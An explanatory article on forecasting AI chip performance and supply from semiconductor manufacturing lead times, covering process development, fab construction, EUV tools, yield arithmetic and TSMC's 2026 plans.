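# Forecasting chip performance from manufacturing lead times, and whether a sudden hardware advance could upset the forecast

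## What is being predicted when people forecast chip performance?

Forecasting chip performance means estimating, some years ahead, how fast computer chips will run, what their computing will cost and how many the industry will make. Chip companies have planned around such estimates for decades. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) now use them too, because training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of arithmetic. Most of it happens on AI chips, which are processors specialised for doing many simple calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

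### From design to data center

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips, but most of them own no factory. Once a design is ready, the company sends it to a foundry, which makes chips for other firms. This step is called tape-out. The foundry is nearly always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Huawei is the main exception. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and its Ascend chips, about 6% of the units in 2025, come through a separate supply chain.

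TSMC makes the chips in fabs, plants that build circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are thin silicon discs 300 millimetres across. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps then carve that pattern into the material beneath. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. Each generation of this technology is called a process, or node. TSMC sells its processes under names such as N7 and N2. The number once referred to a length on the chip, but it no longer measures anything.

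A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, pieces of silicon that each carry one copy of the design. The die of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip, covers 814 square millimetres, so about sixty fit on a wafer. A tiny flaw in one layer can ruin a die, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. Designers allow for flaws. The H100's die has 144 computing blocks, but NVIDIA (2022) specified only 132 for its fastest version, so a die with a few bad blocks can still be sold.

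A bare die needs memory close by before it can be used as an AI chip. A processor that performs hundreds of trillions of operations a second sits idle unless data reaches it fast enough, and memory chips spread around a circuit board connect to it through too few wires. The usual solution is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies with thousands of tiny vertical wires running through it. NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016), a technical introduction to an earlier chip, the P100, describes how the memory stacks and the processor die sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose wiring connects them, inside one package 55 millimetres square. Joining dies and memory in this way is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main version of it is called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate".

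SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM and ship it to TSMC for packaging. Epoch AI describes HBM as the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. The packaged chips go into servers in data centers, where each chip draws around 1,000 watts and needs cooling. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps, so someone who tracks only TSMC can still misjudge the number of finished chips.

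### Where the speed comes from

Chips calculate with microscopic electrical switches called transistors. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components that could be put on a chip at the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years. Moore's law describes what the industry achieved and is not a physical law. It concerns both the number of components and their cost. The number has kept rising, but the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, according to industry estimates reproduced in Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*.

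Smaller transistors used to bring a second benefit. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion, the power used per square millimetre stays constant. Each generation could therefore hold more transistors and switch them faster without running hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s, when voltages could fall no further without the transistors leaking too much current in their "off" state. Constantin notes that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Since then, designers have used the extra transistors mainly to do more calculations at once, which suits AI well. NVIDIA (2026) accurately recounts this history at the start of its annual report ("Moore's Law slowed. Dennard scaling ended.") and presents it as the reason to buy Nvidia's kind of chip.

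Speed also depends on how a chip represents numbers. It is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A FLOP/s figure means little without the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. More bits give more precision but, as Epoch AI explains, take more storage and more computing to process. On the P100, a storage slot built for one 32-bit number can hold two 16-bit numbers, and the chip can work on both at once, which doubles its speed. The H100 added 8-bit formats, which doubled the speed again. One of these formats uses one bit for the sign, four for the number's rough size and only three for its digits. Neural networks tolerate such coarse rounding surprisingly well. But common formats are already down to 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

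### Five measures and one pair of chips

"Chip performance" can refer to at least five quantities: transistor density, FLOP/s per chip, FLOP/s per dollar of hardware (price-performance), FLOP/s per watt, and the total computing power that the industry makes in a year. These grow at different rates, as shown by comparing two of Nvidia's flagship AI chips, the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022, both made by TSMC.

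| Measure | P100 (2016) | H100 (2022) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 25 million | 98 million | 3.9 times |
| FLOP/s per chip, 16-bit | 18.7 trillion | 990 trillion | 53 times |
| FLOP/s per dollar, 16-bit | 3.3 billion | 29 billion | 9 times |
| FLOP/s per watt, 16-bit | 75 billion | 1,410 billion | 19 times |
| Total computing power made per year | depends on the number made | depends on the number made | not a property of a chip |

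These ratios come from the makers' specifications and launch prices. The P100 came in two versions. NVIDIA (2016) gave 18.7 trillion operations a second for the plug-in card, which seems to be the version that Epoch AI priced at $5,700, while NVIDIA listed 21.2 trillion for the module that fits into specialised servers. For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion at 16 bits, twice the number in the table. The advertised figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero in a network that developers have pruned to a set pattern. Ordinary calculations run at half that rate.

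In the best-known comparison of these two chips, Epoch AI reports that the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 ($34,000 against $5,700) and performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, compared with nine times in the table. The nearly twofold difference probably comes from the number format. Counting the H100 at 8 bits and the P100 at 16, the lowest precision each chip offers at full speed, gives a ratio between seventeen and eighteen. A developer whose model trains well in 8 bits gets this larger gain, while one who needs 16 bits gets about half of it.

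A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, removes this ambiguity by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so that switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself count as an improvement. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300, from the current Blackwell generation, delivers roughly 200 times the P100's performance at about 5.5 times its inflation-adjusted launch price, or 37 times the performance per dollar.

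The gap between the first two rows of the table matters most for forecasting chip performance from manufacturing. The H100 has 3.9 times the P100's density and a die a third larger, so it has 5.2 times as many transistors. Yet it does 53 times the arithmetic, or about ten times as much per transistor. A somewhat faster clock explains a little of this (GPUs run slower than ordinary processors and had some room to speed up). Most of it comes from Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply and add blocks of numbers, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. A forecaster in 2016 who knew every detail of TSMC's next three processes would have foreseen the increase in transistors but could still have underestimated the speed by a factor of ten.

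That pair overstates the contribution of design, because Tensor Cores arrived between the two chips. The A100 already had them, and its direct successor, the H100, was 3.2 times as fast at 16 bits. NVIDIA attributed this gain to 22% more computing blocks, twice the work per block in each clock cycle, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. The new 8-bit format doubled the total gain to roughly six times. Even here, manufacturing and design are hard to separate, since the newer TSMC process made room for the extra blocks and allowed the faster clock.

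Price-performance also depends on the seller's profit margin. According to Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar, and Nvidia's GB300 offered a little over twice. Part of the TPU's lead comes from how the chips are priced. Google has built these chips mostly for its own use, so Epoch AI prices them at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's margin. Competition can therefore make FLOP/s per dollar jump or stall even when chip manufacturing hasn't changed.

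The total computing power sold can grow even when individual chips get no faster. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, quarterly spending on the H100 and the H200, which calculate at the same speed, rose from $1.8 billion to $23 billion. The computing power sold in these chips grew about fourteenfold, while FLOP/s per chip stayed the same. Across all the chips in the same data, the computing power sold per quarter rose about fortyfold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Spending grew sixteenfold and performance per dollar only two and a half times, so most of the increase came from buying more chips. An outstanding chip also has little effect on average performance per dollar if it accounts for a small share of spending. The TPU v6e offered high performance per dollar but took less than 3% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, so it barely moved the average.

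All of these are peak figures, which real work seldom reaches. From the P100 to the H100, arithmetic speed rose by a factor of 53, but the speed at which memory supplies data to the processor rose by a factor of only 4.6, and the processor cannot calculate while it waits for data. Constantin, writing around 2023, estimated that training runs achieve 30 to 75% of peak speed at best.

### Two claims about what an observer can see

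The argument for predicting chips from lead times is that a new process takes years to develop, a fab takes years to build and equip, and a designer has to choose a process well before the finished chip goes on sale. If so, the next generations of chips already exist as research results, building sites and machine orders, and an informed outsider can see them coming years ahead. Designers' announcements also give advance notice, but less of it. In the *Business* section of its February 2026 annual filing, NVIDIA described its Rubin platform, which it had already unveiled, and said it expected production shipments in the second half of its fiscal year 2027, roughly August 2026 to January 2027.

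The opposing claim is that a new hardware design could deliver many years of ordinary progress at once, without the warning that manufacturing lead times usually give. A better design can be made in an existing fab, and its maker can keep it secret until launch. NVIDIA attributes its ability to "outpace Moore's Law" to work on architecture, chip design, connections between chips, and software, much of which can't be detected by watching fab construction. A more radical version of the claim is that the jump could come from machines that compute by different physical means, such as light.

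The two claims can both be true because they concern different measures. Lead times should most directly constrain transistor density and total chip output, while design first affects FLOP/s per chip, per dollar and per watt.

Chip performance matters to AI forecasters because it helps determine how much computing goes into a model. Constantin gives that amount as the product of training time, the number of processors, their peak speed, and the share of that speed actually used. The largest training runs already last months, and the share used cannot exceed 100%, so sustained growth has to come from more chips or faster ones. More computing has tended to mean better models; in the relationship that OpenAI found in 2020, ten times the computing lowered a language model's prediction error by about 11%. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time made up 54 to 62% of spending at the leading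 AI companies for which it had a breakdown. If chip performance can be predicted years ahead, one of the main inputs to AI progress can be predicted over the same period. If a new design suddenly made computing ten times cheaper, a billion-dollar training run would cost a hundred million, many more organisations could afford one, and forecasts based on the old chip trend would predict AI advances too late.

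## How many years pass between a new idea for making chips and volume production?

Four major changes in chipmaking reached fabs between 2007 and 2025, from about ten to more than thirty years after they were first demonstrated in a laboratory. Once a chipmaker has decided to build a process around an idea, the wait is shorter and more regular. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chief executive C.C. Wei told investors that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. TSMC plans to have A14, the successor to its newest process, N2, in volume production in 2028.

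Wei had a reason to stress how long this takes, since analysts on the call were asking about competition from Samsung and Intel, and a long lead time protects the company that is ahead. He also gave the figure more loosely, as "more than five years" and "about five years". But outsiders can partly check his claim against the length of the separate stages and the dates of TSMC's recent processes.

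### Decades in the laboratory

A new chipmaking process starts when a research group demonstrates a physical effect once. The group builds a single transistor or prints a single pattern, then publishes the measurements.

Three of the four big changes helped a transistor's gate control its channel. The gate is an electrode whose voltage switches a current through the channel, a strip of silicon. As transistors shrank, the gate's control weakened and leakage grew. High-k metal gates helped by replacing the insulator under the gate, which had become little more than a nanometre thick, with a hafnium-based material that can be thicker without weakening that control. The FinFET stands the channel on edge like a fin, so that the gate covers three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely. The current version, called a nanosheet transistor, stacks several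 thin sheets of silicon. The fourth change, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, uses light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines.

| Technology | First laboratory demonstration | First volume production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gate | late 1990s | 2007 (Intel) | about 10 years |
| FinFET | 1989 | 2011 (Intel) | 22 years |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2018–2019 (Samsung, TSMC) | 32–33 years |
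| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 | 2022 (Samsung), 2025 (TSMC) | 34–37 years |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. The FinFET row starts with a transistor that Hitachi researchers described in 1989. The lag is about thirteen years if measured instead from the late 1990s, when a group at Berkeley built something much closer to the eventual product. Toshiba's gate-all-around device of 1988 was an upright pillar that looked nothing like a stack of nanosheets. The table also includes only large ideas that succeeded.

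Even with those allowances, new transistor types have appeared in the scientific literature long before anyone sold them. The literature is a poor guide to timing, though. By 1990 researchers had shown early forms of the FinFET, the gate-all-around transistor and EUV lithography, but a reader of their papers could not have predicted that the FinFET would arrive in 2011 and the gate-all-around transistor more than a decade later.

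A manufacturer's public commitment is a better signal. Intel showed its own three-sided transistor in 2002, nine years before putting it into production, and its own high-k metal gates in 2003, four years before. According to WikiChip, an online reference on processors, Samsung announced gate-all-around transistors in May 2017, and a report that it had started risk production came five years later, in July 2022.

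Semiconductor Engineering's *Tech Forecast* reproduces a long-range roadmap from imec, a Belgian institute where chipmakers and toolmakers develop future processes together. It puts nanosheets in 2024, "forksheets" in 2028 and stacked transistors, known as CFETs, possibly in 2032. A forksheet puts an insulating wall between the two kinds of transistor a chip needs, and a CFET places one kind on top of the other. So far the roadmap has been more accurate about the general direction than about the dates. TSMC's nanosheets entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, and the process it plans for 2028 uses a second generation of nanosheets instead of forksheets.

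### From one device to a working process

Process development is the work of getting from one good transistor in a laboratory to a fab that makes tens of billions of good ones on each die, on every wafer, every day. It ends with a recipe of many hundreds of steps, each of which has to tolerate small errors in all the others.

Outsiders can follow the last part of this work because foundries advertise it to customers. In July 2026, about two years before planned volume production, TSMC reported that A14 test chips had reached close to 90% on device performance and that close to 90% of its 256-megabit test memories worked. Engineers like to test a process on memory because it repeats the same tiny circuit millions of times, which makes flaws easy to locate.

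The foundry then starts risk production, running customers' chips before it has fully proved the process. This generally begins a year before volume production, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. A14 follows the pattern, with risk production due in 2027.

### Plants and machines

*Increasing Chip Production* (2022), a leaflet from the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), gives 18 to 24 months as the average time to build a fab. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, which makes three to five years from the start of building to full output. The SIA's average covers the whole industry, including simpler plants, so TSMC's figure is the better guide for AI chips.

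Spending therefore increases supply only after a long delay. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January, Wei said that the $52 billion to $56 billion the company then planned to invest in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and a little in 2027. He said the investment was meant to increase supply in 2028 and 2029.

Volume production starts long after a fab's building is finished. TSMC had completed the shell of its second Arizona fab by January 2026 and planned to spend the year moving in and installing tools. It expected volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report and transcript of its October 2026 earnings call. That would be at least eighteen months after the shell was completed, even though TSMC had already brought the schedule forward.

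The supply of EUV machines, the scarcest equipment, limits output. SemiAnalysis estimated that each wafer on TSMC's N3 process would need 30 to 35 EUV exposures, so a fab with ten EUV machines could make only about 15,000 wafers a month. At that rate, a fab making 45,000 wafers a month needs thirty machines, which cost $4.5 billion at $150 million each. Since ASML is the only supplier, its delivery plans limit how much leading-edge capacity the industry can add. TSMC said in July that it works with toolmakers well in advance and foresaw no bottleneck, but in October its finance chief acknowledged that equipment supply was tight.

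A plant takes one to two years to ramp up, and a new process takes longer to make up much of a foundry's output. TSMC's N2 process entered volume production at the end of 2025 and brought in 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. Its predecessor, N3, started in the last quarter of 2022 and overtook the older N5 only in the third quarter of 2026, when it brought in 33% of wafer revenue and N5 brought in 28%. A forecaster who assumes that most new chips use the newest process will be wrong for several years after each launch.

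Capacity for an existing process can grow faster. TSMC is converting N5 tools to make N3 wafers, which needs no new building. It also told investors in April 2026 that it was adding an N3 fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2027, about nine to fourteen months later. In October it announced another there for the first half of 2028, about fifteen to twenty months later. Some of the speed may come from building on an established site for a process that already works. TSMC had probably also begun the work before it told investors, in which case the public gets less warning than the true lead time.

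### Designing for a process that isn't finished

Chip designers have to start before a process is ready. They work from models of how the transistors will behave and from provisional design rules, which set the smallest widths and spacings the fab will accept. They send test chips to the foundry and revise their designs as the process settles. TSMC said in January that it now works with customers at least two to three years in advance. Wei said customers spend two to three years learning to use a process fully, and an approved product then takes another one to two years to ramp up.

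By July 2026 customers were already taping out chips for A14, ahead of schedule and perhaps two years before volume production. After tape-out, a mask shop makes the photomasks, which carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. The lithography machine projects the pattern by shining light through the mask or, in EUV, reflecting light off it. *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2017) reported a survey that found a mask turnaround of about nine and a half days for the most advanced processes then coming into use.

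All this preparation makes it hard for a designer to switch foundries. The designer would have to learn a different process, make new test chips and arrange new capacity, which Wei said would take about five years. The preparation also shows TSMC its customers' product plans several years ahead. Outsiders see little of these plans until the designer announces something.

A new chip design for an existing process takes less time, because the process and most of the plant are already in place. The remaining time goes to designing the chip, making the masks, fabricating the wafers, and packaging the chips.

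### Months inside the fab

Even with everything in place, making a wafer takes months. Engineers estimate the cycle time from the number of patterned layers:

cycle time = mask layers × days per layer

Fabs average 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best manage 0.8, according to Robert Leachman, a professor of industrial engineering at Berkeley cited in a Semiconductor Engineering article. The article gives 40 to 50 layers for a 28-nanometre chip, 60 for the 14- and 10-nanometre generations and 80 to 85 for 7 nanometres. Eighty layers at 1.5 days each take 120 days. A writer for the engineering site EmbeddedRelated, who collected a number of such estimates, prefers a range of 1 to 2 days per layer and thinks the upper end is more likely.

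Direct figures for advanced processes agree fairly well with the formula. In a 2021 statement quoted by EmbeddedRelated, the SIA gave an average of 12 weeks, and 14 to 20 weeks (98 to 140 days) for advanced processes. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for the 2-nanometre generation. The number of layers doesn't grow without limit, because a single EUV exposure can replace several exposures with older light sources. An ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that this could save at least a month at 7 nanometres.

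A wafer spends most of those months waiting. Wafers usually travel in lots of 25, and none leaves a machine until the whole lot is done. A scanner may need only a minute per wafer, but as Leachman pointed out, 45 minutes can pass before a robot takes the lot away. The lot then queues for the next machine. Queues grow as machines get busier, so a fab could shorten its cycle time by leaving machines idle part of the day. But because the machines cost $150 million each, fabs prefer to keep them busy and accept the longer queues.

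Little's law, a result from the theory of queues, connects the waiting to output. In any steady flow:

wafers in process = output rate × cycle time

Semiconductor Engineering gives an example from the equipment maker KLA-Tencor. A fab that holds 12,000 lots and finishes 4,000 a month has a cycle time of three months. At 25 wafers to a lot, it holds 300,000 unfinished wafers and completes 100,000 a month. The law also gives the number of unfinished wafers when output and cycle time are known. A fab that makes 15,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of 120 days holds about 60,000 unfinished wafers, and during a launch it must start nearly that many before it ships the first.

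A foundry's accounts partly show its production lines filling up, because unfinished wafers count as inventory. TSMC's days of inventory rose by six to 80 in the first quarter of 2026 and by seven to 87 in the second, and TSMC attributed the second rise mainly to the N2 ramp. In the third quarter the figure fell to 82 as shipments increased, and N2's share of revenue jumped. Inventory was therefore an early sign of N2 revenue by perhaps one quarter. It is an imprecise sign because it covers every process the company runs, and TSMC attributed part of the first-quarter rise to demand for N3.

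Packaging and testing follow the fab and take up to six more weeks by the SIA's estimate, for a total of up to 26 weeks for an advanced chip. The delay can be much longer when packaging plants are full. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. New packaging methods also take time to reach production. In April TSMC was building a pilot line for CoPoS, a method for larger packages, and expected production a couple of years later.

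Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, hopes to cut the 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent lots, by processing wafers one at a time at every step. It planned to start mass production in 2027, so it has yet to show that this works at scale. If it does, saving 70 days would shorten a five-year lead time by only about 4%. Faster processing could save more time indirectly, because process engineers learn from finished wafers. A team that made one change at a time and waited for the result would get three results a year at 120 days each, and seven at 50. Real teams run many experiments at once and often test just a few steps, so their development would speed up by a smaller factor.

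### What overlaps and what shows

Adding the stages together would overstate the total time, because several of them overlap. TSMC said in October 2026 that it had begun preparing capacity for A14, while engineers were still developing the process and customers were taping out chips for it.

| Stage | Duration | Runs alongside | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device research | 10 to 35 years | several earlier processes | papers, institutes' roadmaps |
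| Process development | several years, the last of them risk production | construction, chip design | foundry roadmaps, test yields |
| Plant construction | 2–3 years | process development | permits, building sites, investment plans |
| Tool installation | 18 months from finished shell to production at one Arizona fab | late process development | toolmakers' orders and deliveries |
| Preparing a chip design | 2–3 years | process development, construction | very little before launch |
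| Ramp | 1–2 years per plant | sale of the first chips | revenue by process, inventory |
| One wafer's passage | 3–5 months | the next wafers | inventory |
| Packaging and test | up to 6 weeks | the next wafers | packaging investment |

This overlap also makes the schedule fragile. A foundry commits billions to a building before it knows what yield the process will achieve, and its customers design products before anyone has measured how the final transistors behave.

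### Working backwards and forwards from A14

TSMC has not published when work on A14 began, but its lead time of five to seven years implies a start between 2021 and 2023 for production in 2028. TSMC (2025) unveiled A14 at a symposium in North America in April 2025, when the work was probably two to four years old and production was about three years away. An outsider who relies on announcements therefore learns of a new process roughly halfway through its lead time.

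If a wholly new process takes at least five years to reach volume production, one started in December 2026 cannot get there before the end of 2031. Any such process that arrives before about 2032 should therefore already be in development. If the minimum is seven years, that date moves to about 2034.

These dates are uncertain because Wei's five to seven years include the ramp, and he didn't define where the ramp ends. He spoke of ramping up "to high-volume production", and TSMC uses much the same phrase for the start of N2 production, which fits the dates above. If he meant a plant at full output, which comes one to two years later, the earliest date for a process started now would be earlier, about 2030. A14 would then have begun between 2022 and 2025, though 2025 is hard to believe because TSMC was already reporting yields ahead of schedule in April of that year.

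The spacing of TSMC's processes supports the existence of a long pipeline. N3 entered production in late 2022 and N2 in late 2025, and A14 should follow in 2028. TSMC introduces a new process about every three years and each takes five to seven years, so it must have about two in development at any time. At that pace, the successor to A14 would arrive around 2031 and its development would have started between 2024 and 2026, so engineers are presumably working on it now, though outsiders know far less about it than about A14.

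The rule applies only to entirely new processes. Variants arrive much faster because they reuse most of an existing process. TSMC scheduled N2P and A16, both related to N2, for the second half of 2026, about a year after N2 itself. A13 and A12 are due in 2029, a year after A14. Chip designs can often carry over too. For example, A13's design rules are compatible with A14's. Variants usually bring modest gains, but a forecast should still include them between 2028 and 2031.

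Rapidus is an independent test of the five-year minimum. The company started in 2022 and builds on research that IBM had already done, so it skipped much of the early development. If it begins mass production in 2027 as planned, it will have taken five years, which fits the minimum, though this is only one case.

Processes can also take longer than planned or turn out worse than expected. TSMC's N3 had the usual years of preparation but still went badly at first. According to SemiAnalysis, the original version was hard to produce with good yields and too expensive for most customers given its modest improvements, and TSMC missed its usual two-year interval between processes. A cheaper version, N3E, followed in 2023. An observer in 2020 could have foreseen N3, but would have learned little from the lead time about when it would be worth buying.

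A foundry may also choose to wait, as TSMC has with High-NA EUV, a sharper form of EUV lithography. *Tech Forecast* expected it between 2025 and 2027. 张 reports that in October 2026 Wei said TSMC would adopt it in 2030, because only then would the technology be mature and its cost suitable for volume production. When an analyst suggested that this put TSMC behind some competitors, Wei denied that adopting it later was a disadvantage.

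So the lead time sets only the earliest date for volume production. A14 has kept to its schedule so far, and in October 2026 TSMC repeated the 2028 date it gave eighteen months earlier, but the process could still slip. As of December 2026, a forecaster can be more confident that no unknown, wholly new process will reach volume production in 2028 than that A14 will.

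## What does an announced chip plant tell an observer?

In May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced that it would build a fab in Arizona to make 20,000 wafers a month on its 5-nanometre process, starting in 2024. An announcement like this mainly helps an observer predict quantity, since it gives how many wafers the plant should add and when. It helps predict performance only by naming the process. Even then, the process can be used for fast or slow chip designs, and other plants are often running it already.

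TSMC's overseas plants are a particularly weak guide to chip performance. According to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei told investors that TSMC gives its newest processes priority on its land in Taiwan, because the fabs running them have to work closely with its researchers. The first Arizona fab began making N4, an improved version of the 5-nanometre process, about two years after N3 entered production in Taiwan. The second should start making N3 in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years after Taiwan did. That will increase the supply of N3 chips, but designers have been able to use N3 since 2022, so the plant won't raise the speed of the best chip.

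Some announced plants have no fixed manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (2026) describes Fab 62, which Intel is building in Arizona and expects to have ready around 2028. Intel hasn't decided whether the plant will run 18A, its current leading process, or 14A, the next one.

### From wafers to chips

Converting a plant's wafers into chips takes one line of arithmetic:

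good chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

An AI chip might join two dies of 800 square millimetres each, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A 300-millimetre wafer fits about 65 such dies. Its area of about 70,700 square millimetres would be enough for 88, but rectangular dies leave unused space around the edge of a circular wafer.

The simplest model of yield, the Poisson model, assumes that flaws land on the wafer at random and that a single flaw ruins a die. If D is the number of flaws per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres, then

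yield = e^(−D × A)

At 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, an 8-square-centimetre die has 0.8 flaws on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−0.8), or 45%. About 29 of the 65 dies therefore work. A plant making 20,000 wafers a month would produce about 580,000 good dies, enough for 290,000 chips a month or 3.5 million a year. (Dividing by two assumes that the manufacturer tests the dies first and packages only the good ones. If it packaged untested pairs, only one chip in five would work.)

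The result depends heavily on the flaw rate, because the dies are so large:

| Flaws per square centimetre | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Two-die chips per month from 20,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 44 | 440,000 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 29 | 290,000 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 13 | 130,000 |

The model somewhat underestimates the number of usable chips, because real flaws tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any, and because chip companies often sell partly faulty dies with the bad blocks switched off, as Nvidia does with the H100. If half the flawed dies in the middle row were good enough to sell, the plant could make 470,000 chips a month instead of 290,000. Foundries seldom publish flaw rates, so an outsider who knows only the number of wafers could easily misjudge the number of AI chips by a factor of two.

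Phone chips are much less sensitive to flaws. About 640 dies of 100 square millimetres fit on a wafer, and 90% of them work when there are 0.1 flaws per square centimetre.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000. Each contains one die of roughly the size in the example. At 29 good dies per wafer, making them would have taken about 27,000 wafers, or 9,000 a month. TSMC announced more than twice that monthly capacity for its first Arizona fab, so one plant of ordinary size could have supplied all of them.

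Those sales had grown fourteenfold over the previous six quarters, but nearly all of the extra wafers must have come from plants that already existed or were nearly finished, because eighteen months is too short to build and fill a fab. Over a year or two, how a foundry divides its wafers among customers can matter more than how many plants it opens.

An observer who assumed that all the wafers from TSMC's first Arizona fab went into AI chips would be far off. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) cites Apple's statement that the fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. If those chips average 100 square millimetres, they take about 170,000 wafers, or roughly 70% of the 240,000 a year that TSMC originally planned. The chip size is a guess and the fab may now be larger than planned, so the exact share is uncertain.

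There is less room for such shifts now than in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21%, according to the call transcript that 张 published. TSMC's fabs are also nearly full. S&P Global (2026) put their utilisation at 96.6% in the second quarter, about four percentage points above analysts' expectations. When plants are this busy, growth depends much more on new ones, so plant announcements become more informative.

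### Following a plant from permit to production

Signs of a plant's progress appear before it makes any chips, and the later signs are usually better evidence. Companies need permits early, but a permit doesn't commit them to build. Intel began the permitting process for an expansion in Oregon in February 2024, and Tom's Hardware found no announced construction start more than two years later. Satellite images can confirm that a building is going up, though they show little of what happens inside. Job advertisements can reveal a change in the pace of work, as when Bechtel, the main contractor on Intel's delayed site in Ohio, posted many construction jobs there in January 2026.

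A chipmaker may break ground on a plant before it has firm production plans. The United States offers a 35% tax credit for investment in chip plants, but only if construction begins by the end of 2026. Under Treasury rules, a company can meet that deadline by doing some physical work or spending 5% of the cost, which gives it a reason to start early. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, and gave no production date. The credit may not have influenced the timing, but the groundbreaking alone is weak evidence of when the fab will produce chips.

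Installing tools is a stronger commitment, because the machines cost more than the building and are scarce. The first tools for TSMC's first Arizona fab had arrived by December 2022 (TSMC, 2022), and volume production followed about two years later. TSMC was installing tools in the second fab in October 2026, and production there should start nine to twelve months after that. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that tools will start moving into the third fab in September 2027. If production follows nine months to two years later, it will begin between mid-2028 and late 2029. TSMC's target is only "by the end of the decade", so the tool date narrows the forecast considerably. The estimate is based on two plants, and the third will run the newer N2 and A16 processes, which may take longer to get working.

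Chipmakers order machines even earlier, and they order all their EUV machines from ASML. An analyst on TSMC's July 2026 call said ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028, and asked whether competitors might take the extra machines. An order book shows how much equipment is on the way but may not show which plant will get it.

SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) combines many of these clues. SEMI is a trade association for the chip industry and its suppliers, and the forecast is a spreadsheet that it updates every quarter and sells to non-members for $5,600. The edition for the third quarter of 2026 lists 1,612 plants and production lines, including 150 future ones to which SEMI assigns varying probabilities of starting volume production. SEMI says its analysts talk to company executives, visit sites, and read financial statements and press releases. It doesn't publish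 a formula for the probabilities and describes the inputs to its model as "best-educated estimates", so the probabilities appear to rest largely on the analysts' judgement.

Even rough probabilities are better than counting every announced plant as certain. Suppose three planned fabs would each make 20,000 wafers a month, and their chances of opening are 90%, 50% and 20%. Their expected output is

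20,000 × (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 32,000 wafers a month

or about half the 60,000 that the companies announced. The true total could be far from 32,000, because the same downturn can stop several plants at once.

SEMI's totals also show why a forecaster should look at individual plants. SEMI expects spending on chipmaking equipment to grow by 29% in 2026 and 14% in 2027, but the industry's capacity to grow by only 5% and 6%. Advanced fabs need more equipment per wafer, and machines bought this year may not add output until later. AI chips also use a small share of the world's wafers, and the chips' total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, so worldwide wafer capacity is a poor guide to AI computing power.

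### TSMC's plans in 2026

TSMC's capital budget deserves more weight than most announcements, partly because the company sees its customers' plans and doesn't take them at face value. Wei told investors in July 2026 that every customer gives him an honest forecast, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Each customer expects to win a large share of the market, and they can't all be right. TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centers at the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips. By October it had sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at American data centers.

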